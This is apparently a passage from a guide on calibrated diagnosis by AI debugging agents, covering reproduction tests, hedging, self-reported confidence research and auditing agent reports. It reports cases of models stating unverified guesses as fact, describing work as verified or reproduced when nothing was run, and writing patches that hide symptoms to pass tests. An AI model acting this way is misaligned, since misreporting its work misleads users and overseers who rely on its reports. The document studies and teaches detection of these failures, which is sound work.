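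The true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, even though none of the 40 bugs were missed. All the warnings came from Android kernel drivers, and the harness checks don't cover every possible mistake. Formal analysis also establishes only what code can do, so it wouldn't show whether the shop's payment provider was slow on a given afternoon.

The shop's agent could make the same kind of mistake, though. It might read the migration script, see that the last line releases the lock, and rule out the lock as the cause. But if the script crashed halfway, it never reached that line. The agent would have much better evidence for or against that cause if it checked the database's current locks during a hang.

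### What a reproduction test establishes

A reproduction test is a short program that triggers the bug on demand. It fails on the faulty version and should pass once the bug is gone. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the change from failing to passing shows that the test distinguishes those two versions. It doesn't show that the fix handles other cases or leaves the rest of the program intact. Developers use regression tests, which should pass both before and after the fix, to check whether the fix has broken anything else.

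A reproduction test has to fail because of the reported bug. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that accepts a failing test only after a review confirms that the failure matches the issue. But attempts to derive a reproduction test from the issue text succeed on roughly a third of real issues or fewer, according to *StatePortal* (2026).

For the shop, an agent could replace the payment provider with a fake one that answers after 30 seconds. Checkout would hang and the log would stay empty, as the owner described. This would prove that a slow provider *can* cause the symptom, but not that it did. The agent could write an equally convincing test for the pool, the name lookup or the lock.

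A fix can also pass the test by hiding the symptom. Suppose the agent makes checkout stop waiting for the payment call after five seconds and show "order received". The test passes and the hangs stop, but the shop fails to charge some customers. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) has a category for patches that pass every developer-written test by using a narrow rule fitted to the observed failure.

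In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Linux kernel crashes. The agents stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches closely matched the developers' fixes. The other patches weren't all bad, because the comparison required the same structure and logic, and a bug can have several valid fixes. Still, stopping a crash is weak evidence that an agent understood it.

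Agents that write their own tests face a further problem, because one misunderstanding can shape both the test and the fix. Wu and colleagues report that, for two older models, 22% and 33% of the patches that passed generated tests failed a hidden evaluation. When the models revised their patches against the generated tests, those shares rose to 26% and 36%. Revision increased the number of patches that passed both the generated tests and the hidden evaluation by 8 and 9 respectively, but it increased the number that passed only the generated tests by 14 and 13.

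*SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) measured how well generated tests separate good patches from bad ones across 619 tasks. The best main configuration reproduced the bug on 59% of the tasks, but it both reproduced the bug and classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9%. The second measure is strict, because one misclassified patch fails the whole task.

Trying a test on deliberately wrong fixes can help strengthen it. The system in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) shows the agent any wrong fix that its test accepted and tells it to debug again from the symptom, since the agent's own fix may miss the same problem. In the shop's case, the "order received" patch would be a good wrong fix to try. A test that also checks whether the customer was charged would reject it.

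### When the fix works but the cause is unproven

It takes a while to know whether a fix for an intermittent bug worked. If one checkout in 20 hangs at random, there is a 36% chance of seeing 20 clean checkouts in a row with the bug still there. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 clean checkouts, and more if the hangs cluster at busy hours. For this reason, Huang and colleagues tried to trigger each crash 25 times on the patched kernel.

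Suppose the shop enlarges the pool and the hangs really do stop. Releasing the change restarts the application, which might also end the process that was holding a lock, and a slow payment provider might have recovered by itself. Using the earlier starting probabilities and some illustrative likelihoods:

| | Pool | Payment | DNS | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
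| Likelihood that the hangs stop after the edit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability once they have stopped | **0.61** | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood that they return only on a server with the old pool size | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both results | **0.93** | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The successful fix raises the probability that the pool was the cause only from 0.40 to 0.61. Putting the old pool size back on one server, with the same restart, is a much better check, because the other possible causes wouldn't explain why the hangs returned only on that server. But it makes a few more customers wait 30 seconds. Timing a slow checkout before the edit could have given the shop about equally strong evidence without bringing the bug back.

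## Stating the diagnosis with the right confidence

If the shop's hangs stopped after the connection pool got bigger, that alone is not enough evidence to write "Fixed, it was the connection pool." That diagnosis would be fair if the hangs then returned only on the server with the old pool size.

### A test for a useful hedge

A hedge is a phrase that limits how strongly a writer asserts something, such as "probably" or "I can't be certain". A useful hedge does three things:

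1. It identifies the uncertain claim.
2. It gives an idea of how uncertain that claim is.
3. It names an observation that would settle the matter.

A useful diagnosis includes a suspected cause, a confidence level, and a way to check it. "This could have many causes" has none of these. "I'm about 40% sure it's the pool" has the first two, and adding "and timing one slow checkout would show whether I'm right" tells the owner what to do next.

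Confidence is easy to overstate when the most likely cause has a probability below 50%. If there is a 40% chance that the pool caused the bug, "it's probably the pool" is too strong, even if no other single cause is more likely. "The pool is my best guess, but I wouldn't bet on it" is closer.

Two people may also disagree about how sure "fairly likely" is, but they will still run the same trace if the hedge specifies one. This makes the third requirement the most useful in practice. Sometimes no observation can meet it, and whoever writes the diagnosis should then admit that the cause will stay unknown and suggest what to log in case the hangs come back.

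### Three sentences about the checkout, rewritten

Here is an overclaimed diagnosis, written when the model has only the owner's message:

> Tuesday's release is using up your database connections, so roll it back.

A better version would be:

> My best guess is that Tuesday's release holds database connections for too long, but I'm only about 40% confident. Timing each step of one slow checkout would show whether it's waiting for a connection.

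Nobody has checked the connections, so the rewrite states the claim about them as a guess. It also drops the instruction to roll back, because that instruction presents a full rollback as the fix when the cause is still unconfirmed. Rolling back one server as a test would be fine.

The next sentence is over-hedged. The model writes it after seeing a trace in which the payment call took the whole 30 seconds:

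> It's possible that the payment step might be contributing to some of the delay, although other factors could also be involved.

This is what the trace supports:

> In the checkout we traced, the payment call took the full 30 seconds. I don't know yet whether the provider was slow or something on your network delayed the call. The provider's record of that request would help show which.

The length of the payment call was measured, so it doesn't need a "possible" or "might". Who caused the wait is uncertain, so the rewrite uses the hedge there.

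A vague diagnosis has a different fault:

> There seems to be a performance issue in the checkout flow.

This would still be true whichever cause turned up, and the owner already knew it. With no more evidence than the original message, the model could write:

> Checkout finishes and you see no errors, so it's probably waiting for something that eventually succeeds. I can't tell whether that's the database, the payment provider or a name lookup. Could you log how long each step takes and send me the times for the next slow checkout?

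The first sentence now makes a claim that could turn out to be false, for instance if the application discards its error messages. It also gives the owner a reason to look for slow steps instead of failed ones.

### A format for a written diagnosis

A written diagnosis can keep these things apart by giving each its own line. This is how the shop's ticket might look before and after the trace:

| | Before the trace | After the trace |
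|---|---|---|
| Observed | The owner reports that since Tuesday's deploy checkout sometimes hangs for about 30 seconds, then works, with no errors in the log. | The same, plus a trace of one slow checkout. The name lookup finished quickly and the payment call then took 30 seconds. |
| Inferred | Some step waits and eventually succeeds. The deploy may be connected. | The delay arises somewhere between sending the charge and receiving the answer. The deploy may be a coincidence. |
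| Leading cause and confidence | Exhausted connection pool, about 40% | Slow payment provider, 75% to 90% |
| Rivals still standing | Payment provider, lock left by the migration, DNS timeout, something else | A proxy or other equipment between checkout and the provider. Other slow checkouts may also have a different cause. |
| Next check | Time each step of one slow checkout. | Ask the provider when it received that request and when it answered. A 30-second gap points to the provider, and a quick answer points to the network in between. |

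The range in the right-hand column comes from the earlier calculation, where the lower figure allowed for a cause that nobody had listed. It's better to report the whole range than only the higher figure.

For the silent application, the agent's claim about the audio component would have belonged under "inferred". It also helps to record each cause that a check has ruled out, along with the observation that ruled it out. Otherwise, whoever reopens the ticket may investigate the name lookup again.

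Suppose the provider's records show that it received the request at once and took 30 seconds to answer. The ticket should now read "The payment provider took 30 seconds to answer this request", with no "may" or "appears to". A model that keeps hedging is also making an error, because its stated confidence is lower than the evidence warrants. The shop might repeat a check it has already done, or put off complaining to the provider. The only remaining caveat is that other hangs could have other causes, which the shop could check with a few more traces.

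### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks a model to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for missing facts in the context, in files or on the web. It should then attempt an answer and mention what further information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. Where possible, it should start on the work while it waits for a reply.

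Two of OpenAI's examples resemble debugging. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name. OpenAI counts both a bare "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen as violations.

The other example is a question about why one company wants to buy another, when neither has confirmed a reason. A good answer includes what reports suggest, other possible motives, and a note that there is no official confirmation. Stating one motive as fact breaks the rule in the same way as a confabulated diagnosis. Replying that it's hard to say and all speculation also breaks it, because that is a blanket hedge.

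OpenAI wants a model to express uncertainty whenever that would, or should, change what the user does. By this standard, a model should say if it is unsure whether the pool or a lock causes the hang, because the fixes differ, but it usually doesn't need to mention doubt about whether the hang lasts 29 or 31 seconds. Hedging also matters more when the model is less certain or a wrong answer could do more harm.

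The Model Spec then ranks the possible outcomes, from a confident right answer at the top through a hedged right answer, no answer and a hedged wrong answer down to a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no numbers attached, but made-up scores show how it might work. Say the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −4 and −15 points. The average scores are then:

| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Confident answer | Hedged answer | No answer |
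|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10.0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 40% (the pool, before any check) | −5.0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 89% (the provider, after the trace) | +7.3 | +6.7 | 0 |

With these scores, a hedged answer is best when the chance of being right is between 33% and about 85%. Other scores would move those boundaries. The ranking also omits an important fact about debugging, that a wrong guess can lead the user to the right cause if it comes with a good check.

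OpenAI's rules favour conversational phrases such as "I think" over percentages unless the user or developer asks for numbers. An owner who wants a figure on the confidence line may therefore have to ask for one.

OpenAI has since revised the document several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The question "Why is the new release exhausting our pool?" contains such an unsupported premise. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists a larger revision on October 29 that reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, adjusted some default behaviours, and removed most of the detailed advice on style. The default against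 percentages may have changed in that revision.

A published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually no more than three months ahead of what the company's models do. The article also lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among the aspects of behaviour that often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. A model that follows instructions well may still be bad at expressing how certain it is.

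Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and plays a crucial role in training them. Anthropic says it wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty. The constitution came out in January 2026, six months before Opus 5, but Anthropic's review of that model's training still found confident answers that the working notes didn't support.

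### What a model's own percentage measures

The easiest way to fill in the confidence line is to ask the model how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what such reports measure, using a design adapted from experiments on how rats and monkeys judge their own decisions.

In the first phase, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence, without being told about the second phase. In the second, it is shown its answer and decides whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The confidence rating might predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model would give it to the user.

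Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answer two sets of multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning. He scored each confidence signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. He scored predictions of the later decision the same way, so he could subtract one score from the other.

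For comparison, Kumaran used the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D when it picks an answer, which most users never see. He used separate questions to adjust these probabilities to a meaningful scale.

| Confidence signal | Score for sorting right from wrong answers | Median advantage when predicting the model's later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a ten-step scale with labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
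| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Probability of the chosen letter | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The models' reported confidence ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, and clearly better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. The letter probabilities were about equally good at both. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 reported a confidence of exactly 100 more than 98% of the time, so Kumaran left its ratings on that set out of the analysis of numerical ratings.

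The gap might arise because a model's rating is a noisy estimate of whether its answer is right, and the model withholds any answer rated below some cut-off. The rating would then predict the decision very well, because the decision follows from it, but would predict correctness only as well as the noise allows. Kumaran raises this objection and tests it by removing the part of each rating that overlapped with the letter probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance.

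He also examined the internal states of two of the models. Just after a model answered, its state already contained information about whether it would later withhold that answer, although it had not yet been told it could. In Gemma 4, shifting that state along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers. The difference between predicting decisions and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, on four question sets that included some very hard free-form questions.

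If this carries over to debugging, an agent's report of 85% confidence that the pool is the cause may mostly reflect its readiness to edit the pool settings. This is an inference, because Kumaran tested questions with known answers, not bug reports. The letter probabilities are also hard to apply to debugging, since a diagnosis in ordinary prose has no option letters.

The confidence figures do carry some information. Even the weakest scores were slightly above chance, and every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points depending on the model and the questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also provides some evidence that self-reports help a model decide when to ask for clarification. A low figure is therefore a reasonable prompt to look for missing information, but a high one is poor evidence that the diagnosis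 is right.

### Confidence computed from the evidence

A study of real network faults gives a more direct reason to distrust a model's stated confidence. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026), language models diagnosed 87 recordings of Wi-Fi traffic from company networks. The model gave its confidence as exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, and its confidence clustered there regardless of how hard the diagnosis was. So the shop's owner might well see the same 0.95 when the model blames the pool before the trace and when it blames the payment provider afterward.

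A better figure would have to reveal mistakes like this one from the study. A device joining a protected Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point. One recording stopped after the second message, and a human expert rightly called it inconclusive. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded that the access point had rejected the device because of a wrong password. Anyone relying on that diagnosis would have looked for a password problem that may not have existed.

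In another recording, the third message was missing but the fourth was there, so the exchange must have succeeded and the recorder had probably missed one. Sonnet described the missing message as present on one run, and on another it noticed the gap and concluded that the exchange had failed.

A third recording showed a device looking up a web address. It tried an encrypted lookup, got no reply, switched to an ordinary lookup and received the address. Sonnet reported that the lookup had failed. Everything it cited was in the recording, but that evidence didn't support its conclusion.

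Henry and colleagues therefore ignore the model's own figure and compute a reliability score from three other things:

- the validity of the evidence, including whether the cited pieces of traffic exist in the recording and fit the verdict
- whether repeated runs reach the same verdict
- whether a model from a different family agrees

Each verdict requires different evidence. A model that confirms a fault must cite traffic that shows the failure, and a model that answers "insufficient evidence" must cite evidence that the recording is incomplete. This applies the standard for a useful hedge to a whole verdict, because the model has to justify its doubt as well as its certainty.

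The shop could do something similar by hand. It could look up the trace the model cites, ask for a diagnosis in a fresh session, and give the same evidence to a second model. Checking the citation is the most useful of the three, since different sessions or models may agree only because they make the same familiar guess. But checking the citation would not have caught the mistake about the web address, so someone also has to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

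### What hedging costs the reader

Too much caution can be as damaging as too little. Henry and colleagues tried to improve their diagnoses by generating nine candidates and taking a majority vote. A single analysis had scored 0.912 for how well its evidence matched a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.871 for human experts. The vote lowered the score to 0.842, because many candidates gave safe verdicts and outnumbered a correct one. It labelled half of the confirmed failures "no issue" or "insufficient evidence".

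The extra candidates were useful when a further step compared all the candidates with the recording instead of counting votes. This raised the score to 0.957.

People also seem to dislike needless hedging, though the evidence is informal. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said it had cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Users apparently objected to too much certainty as well as too many caveats. The announcement gives no figures, and it concerns everyday conversation, so it can't show which wording helps an engineer.

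People may also prefer wording that doesn't help them, since a confident wrong diagnosis can be pleasant to read. A proper experiment would give engineers the same diagnosis in three wordings: a flat assertion, a hedge on the whole diagnosis, and a hedge that names the doubtful claim and a way to check it. It would measure what the engineers checked, how long they took, and how many wrong fixes they made.

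As a rough example, suppose a model produces 100 diagnoses. A discriminating check supports 60 of them, and 95% of those are right. The other 40 are guesses, and 40% of those are right. Rechecking a diagnosis takes half an hour and always reveals any mistake.

| Wording | What the reader can do | Time spent | Wrong diagnoses that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all 100 | Trust them all | None | 27 |
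| The same for all 100 | Check them all | 50 hours | 0 |
| Different for guesses and verified causes | Check only the 40 guesses | 20 hours | 3 |

The first two rows apply both to a model that always sounds certain and to one that always adds the same disclaimer. In either case, the reader can't tell the 40 guesses from the 60 verified causes, and has to spend another 30 hours checking or let 24 more mistakes through.

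## Auditing a diagnosis you have been given

When every diagnosis comes in the same confident wording, a reader can still find the guesses by checking what each claim rests on. This takes less work than solving the bug again:

1. Split the diagnosis into separate claims.
2. Mark each claim as observed, inferred or unsupported.
3. Open the evidence that the diagnosis cites.
4. Check that the cause came before the effect.
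5. Find out why the author dropped each rival cause.
6. Ask what would have looked different if a rival had been the real cause.

Suppose an agent sends the shop's owner this:

> Tuesday's release is exhausting the connection pool. The time checkout spends waiting for a connection jumped at 14:02. Payment calls were slow too, but that's a downstream effect. The migration finished cleanly, so it isn't a lock.

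(A downstream effect is a symptom in one part of a system that comes from a fault in another part.) The owner's notes might look like this:

| Claim | Mark | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time jumped at 14:02. | Observed | Open the graph and read the time. |
| The release is exhausting the pool. | Inferred | Put the old version back on one server. |
| The slow payment calls are a downstream effect. | Inferred | See whether they slowed down before or after 14:02. |
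| The migration finished cleanly. | Unsupported | Open the migration's log. The agent read only the script. |

An inferred claim starts from an observation and goes beyond it, which is fine if the author says it is an inference. An unsupported claim isn't based on any observation.

Suppose the owner finds that payment calls slowed down at 14:00, two minutes before the jump. The full pool can't have caused a slowdown that came first. The mechanism was doubtful anyway, since a full pool delays checkout but doesn't make an outside company answer more slowly. The last step weakens the diagnosis most, because a slow provider would produce the same jump. The only observation in the diagnosis therefore also fits another cause.

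### A release that looked healthy

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes excerpts from real work sessions that are good practice for auditing a diagnosis. In one, an employee switched on a change to a live service and asked the model to watch for trouble. About six minutes in, the model reported that the service looked healthy, with no change in errors. An hour later, it still found no reason to switch the change off.

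The model had observed only that the count for one named error was zero, while 77,000 errors were recorded under other names. Anyone who opened the evidence would have found a search for a single error name, and could have realized that it would return zero even if the release were failing in some other way.

Once the team knew there was an incident, the model estimated that it had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests. The real number was around a million. The model had counted requests using a record that each one normally produces, but the worst-affected requests, which hung until the user gave up or until they hit a one-hour limit, never produced one. The shop could make the same mistake by measuring the hang from a log of completed orders, since customers who close the page halfway don't appear there.

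### Check the times

Later in that session, the model listed a third kind of error as part of the incident. The user said this was weird to see and asked whether the model was sure. The third error wasn't part of the incident. Its alert had fired at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before anyone switched on the change. A helper agent had reported that the alert fired "at T−4 min", meaning four minutes before the change, and the model had repeated this without noticing that it disproved the connection.

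This check takes seconds, but it can only rule a cause out. A cause has to come before its effect, but the earliest odd event isn't necessarily the cause. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, encountered this problem with an agent that diagnoses faults in microservices. The agent has to work out which component failed, how and when, from half an hour of a system's measurements, logs and traces. Its instructions were to favour the candidate that had behaved abnormally first.

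When the researchers deleted that rule, the agent's fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. Its typical error in the starting time fell from 700 seconds to 34. They think the rule misled the agent because the half-hour often opened while the system was still recovering from the previous fault. In a sister set of faults, the median gap between one fault and the next was under 27 minutes. (The comparison is a single run, so the exact gain could be partly luck.)

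Timing is good for ruling causes out. The timing of the slow payment calls, at 14:00, rules out the pool as their cause, but it doesn't prove that the provider caused the hangs. The clocks on two machines can also disagree by a few seconds, so a very small gap shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

### A test that nobody ran

Anthropic also describes a session in which the model helped a user look for bugs in a new feature for storing credentials, such as access keys. The model reported that when two stores held a credential with the same name, it was "indeterminate" which one a program would get. If so, one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials, a serious security hole.

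The user suspected that there was no proof and asked. The model looked up the session it had created to test for the problem and found zero events, because it had done nothing after opening the session. It admitted that the word "indeterminate" suggested it had seen the result vary, when it had never looked. The bug may still be real, since the empty session is not evidence for or against it.

"Reproduced", "intermittent", "confirmed" and "verified" all imply that somebody ran something, so a reader should ask to see the run. In another of Anthropic's sessions, the model told a user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end". It had checked the setup in several ways but had not run the report. The user ran it straight away, and it failed.

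### Why 41 out of 886 isn't a clean rate

The sessions come from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. Anthropic had Claude screen the transcripts with two prompts, one for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, and one for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make or that would surprise or concern colleagues. Anthropic then grouped the problems into clusters. The largest cluster it reported was unverified guesses stated as fact, with 41 of the 886 uses, or 4.6%. The next largest, with 16, was work that the model wrongly reported as done or verified.

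The 4.6% figure does not measure how many of the model's diagnoses were guesses, because many of the 886 uses presumably involved no diagnosis, and people state guesses about things other than the causes of bugs. The screening also favoured obvious mistakes, so it could easily have missed a guess that sounded sensible or happened to be right. The clusters also separate behaviour that a reader would want to count together. The release is one of the 41, the credential bug is in a separate cluster of 3 for invented details, and the revenue report is one of the 16.

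Anthropic says it includes the sizes "to give an idea of the frequency of each issue". It picked the examples to show where the model falls short of human researchers, so they aren't typical sessions.

The company's July card for Opus 5 also reports confident guesses but gives no rate, so the two cards can't show whether such guesses are becoming more or less common.

### When a rival is dismissed in one line

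The causes an agent rejected deserve as much attention as the one it chose. In one case from Gopal and Krishnan's study of an agent, the faulty component was a shipping service overloaded with disk reads. The agent found the service, identified when the problem started to within the allowed margin, and noted the "very large" reads. It then dismissed the service in one line as a later and probably downstream effect, and blamed the checkout service.

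The data didn't support that choice:

| | Checkout service (blamed) | Shipping service (the real fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Disk reads | 431 | 8,338 |
| Amount read | 15.5 MB | 2,410 MB |
| What the agent wrote down | The numbers | "Very large" |

The shipping service had read 155 times as much data, but the agent couldn't compare the two because it had replaced its numbers with an adjective. Mythos 5 gave a similar explanation for one of its own errors during the release incident, saying that the mechanism had been in the trace data all along and that its prose "kept compressing away the load-bearing detail".

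In another case, a shopping-cart service was at fault. The agent measured rises of 1,977% and later 34,337% in the service's response time, but dismissed the service as mostly a symptom and blamed a machine whose anomalies had started earlier.

Gopal and Krishnan gave a second agent the correct answers and had it look for evidence leading to them. The original agent had named the wrong component in 37 of 70 cases. In 36 of those, the second agent found evidence for the right one, either in what the original agent had retrieved or in data it could have used. This is probably too harsh on the original agent, because evidence is much easier to find when you already know the answer. Two engineers reviewed 30 of the second agent's judgments and mostly agreed with them, but they knew the answers too.

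The researchers suggest that an agent should have to name the measurement it checked before it drops a candidate, and justify the decision against the numbers. When they reran the shipping case with written rules about telling faults apart, the agent recorded the read volumes and rejected the checkout service. (They had developed those rules on the same set of faults, so this isn't an independent test.)

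"It's a downstream effect" is a causal claim, so a reader can ask what the cause was, how it produced the effect and which of the two started first. The shop's agent answered none of these questions when it dismissed the slow payment calls as a downstream effect.

### Sixteen warning signs

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* offers a longer list of 16 reasoning failures to look for. Its researchers gave six open models the alerts from 300 faults in two test systems, along with a description of how the components were connected. The models either answered in one go or investigated with simple tools, and had to propose three causes in order of likelihood. The researchers compiled the list from 170 of the outputs, then had GPT-5 look for the failures in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 30 with very high agreement.

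Here is the list in plainer words, with examples from the shop. The last five usually show up only in the full record of a session, so they are hard to spot in a finished diagnosis.

| Sign | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The agent quotes a "pool exhausted" message that isn't in the log. |
| Misread measurement | It takes a fall in free connections as a sign that the pool has room. |
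| Blaming the messenger | Checkout reports a slow payment call, so the agent blames checkout. |
| Wrong order | It blames Tuesday's release for hangs that began on Monday. |
| No route to the symptom | It blames a server that checkout never contacts. |
| Too specific | It blames one server, though all of them hang in the same way. |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | It pursues one odd warning and ignores hundreds of slow payment calls. |
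| Weak evidence | Its proof is a spike that a lock would also produce. |
| Faulty logic | One card payment fails, so it concludes that the whole provider is down. |
| Contradiction | It says the log is empty and then quotes an error from it. |
| Wrong sums | It reports that half of all checkouts hang, when one in 20 does. |
| Belief not updated | A trace clears the pool, but the final answer still blames it. |
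| Pretend results | It can't open the database, assumes there is a lock, and later treats the lock as a finding. |
| Rambling | It speculates for pages about something that one look at the log would settle. |
| Going in circles | It keeps rewriting the same plan and never carries it out. |
| Fixation | It suspects the pool from the start and never seriously considers anything else. |

The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a summary of a study, lists invented evidence and weak evidence as the most common reasoning failures. Weak evidence appeared in over 70% of the runs that GPT-5 examined. The average run had about five different failures, so finding one is a poor indicator of whether the answer is wrong.

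Four of the signs are more informative than the rest: fixation, going in circles, an arbitrary choice of evidence, and a belief that wasn't updated. When any of them was present, the model's success rate was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. A reader with only a few minutes should probably check for these first. Fixation can often be seen in a finished diagnosis that mentions no serious alternative, and an arbitrary choice of evidence in one that relies on a minor alert and leaves bigger ones unexplained.

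Runs with weak evidence were right slightly more often, but this comes from how the researchers counted and doesn't mean that weak evidence is harmless. A run counted as right if any of its three causes was correct, and as having weak evidence if the evidence for any of the three was weak. A model that was fairly sure of one cause still had to fill out its answer with two more.

There are other reasons to treat the percentages as rough. GPT-5 had the correct answers while it checked for failures. It was instructed not to mark a failure just because the tested model was wrong, but having the answers may still have strengthened the link. The tested models were also fairly weak. The best one ranked the right component and type of fault first in 31% of cases on the easier system and under 4% on the harder one. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, or make different ones.

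### Scoring a report claim by claim

Someone who receives dozens of diagnoses a day can't audit each of them by hand. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, describes a system from Oracle that automates part of the work. A language model acts as the judge and sorts the claims in a report into four groups:

| Group | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The evidence supports the claim. | The payment call took 30 seconds. |
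| Ungrounded | Nothing supports or refutes it. | The provider is short of servers. |
| Contradicted | The evidence refutes it. | The log shows a timeout error. |
| Complementary | It adds another view that doesn't conflict with the rest. | Connection waits also rose a little. |

Each claim gets a weight based on the kind of evidence behind it. A result from a tool counts for close to 1, and a model's own inference counts for less. The system then computes a score:

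S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The penalty ρ is between 0 and 1, with a reference setting of 0.5. The system releases a report unchanged if it scores 0.80 or more. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, the system rewrites the summary from the same evidence, which takes little compute. If the score is below 0.65, it investigates again.

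The formula penalizes a contradicted claim less than an ungrounded one. Suppose a report has three grounded claims and one ungrounded claim, each with a weight of 1. It scores 3/4, or 0.75, and the system rewrites it. If the evidence instead contradicts the fourth claim, the score rises to 3/3.5, or 0.86, and the system releases the report. Anyone using this method for debugging should stop every report that contains a contradicted claim, whatever its score.

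That would help only if the judge detected contradictions, and it mostly didn't. Kamelhar tested the system on FEVER, a set of short claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. In a test on 50 claims, three judge models caught between 15% and 31% of those the evidence refuted. In a test on 200 claims, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 6%.

With Opus 4.7 as the judge, 100 of the 200 claims passed, but only 18 did when the system treated claims in the complementary group as ungrounded. Kamelhar presents this difference as the best argument for having a fourth group. But the judge had put 44% of the claims that FEVER labels "not enough info" into that group, so the system was passing claims that lacked enough evidence.

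This could be a particular problem for diagnoses. Kamelhar's example of complementary claims is a delay that correlates with both a network event and a busy processor, and both correlations can be real. But if a report gives both the pool and a lock as the cause of the hangs, those are competing explanations until evidence distinguishes between them, and naming both shouldn't raise the score.

These tests also used one short claim at a time, so the weights for different kinds of evidence cancelled out. In later tests, the system scored longer summaries containing deliberate overstatements, which are closer to a real incident report. The number that passed depended heavily on which model judged them, with Opus 4.7 strict and GPT-5.4 lenient. The four groups are useful for sorting claims, but the score isn't yet a good reason to skip reading the report.

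### Does asking "are you sure?" help?

Questioning the model's claims worked in Anthropic's sessions. When the user asked about the strange alert, the model checked the time and withdrew its claim. Later in that review, it remarked that this was the third time the user's doubts had caught something real. The question about the credential bug exposed the empty test. In a more typical session, the model said a run had verified some work, although the code had changed since that run. The user had to push it to run the final version.

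These examples can't show how often a model abandons a correct claim, because Anthropic mostly chose them to illustrate mistakes. The withdrawn claims that Yang and colleagues collected have a similar limit. A model that gave in to every objection would have withdrawn all of these claims too. Giving in is a real risk, since models have contradicted their own stated beliefs under pressure in tests such as MASK.

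How much a retraction means depends on how the model treats its correct answers. Suppose its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, and compare two made-up models:

| | Reconsiders the evidence | Gives in to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a wrong diagnosis | 80% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Withdraws a right diagnosis | 20% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Chance that a withdrawn diagnosis was wrong | 86% | 60% |
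| Chance that a diagnosis it stands by is right | 73% | 40% |

Questioning the model that gives in doesn't help a user tell whether its diagnosis is right. Its diagnoses were wrong 60% of the time before the challenge, and they are wrong 60% of the time whether it withdraws them or keeps them. Both models withdraw most of their wrong diagnoses, so a user who remembers only the mistakes they caught would think both respond well to criticism.

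One way to tell them apart is to challenge something you have already verified. If the owner has seen in the trace that the payment call took 30 seconds, they can ask "are you sure?" about that too. A model that apologises and changes its mind would probably have done the same about anything else.

The reason given for a retraction also matters. "The alert fired before the change" is convincing whichever model says it, because anyone can look up the two times, while "You're right, I should have been more careful" gives the owner nothing to check. If the model then offers a new cause, such as the lock instead of the pool, that diagnosis needs its own audit, because it may be another guess even if the model states it confidently.

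A more specific question makes the model less likely to just agree with the user, because it doesn't hint at the answer the user wants. The owner could ask, "What have you seen that you wouldn't have seen if the payment provider were the cause?" The owner can then check any observation the model names. Without one, the pool diagnosis is still a guess, however confident the wording.

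## Testing a model for confabulated diagnoses

An audit covers one diagnosis, but someone choosing between models needs to know how often each one states an unproven cause as fact across many bugs. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a lucky guess counts as a success.

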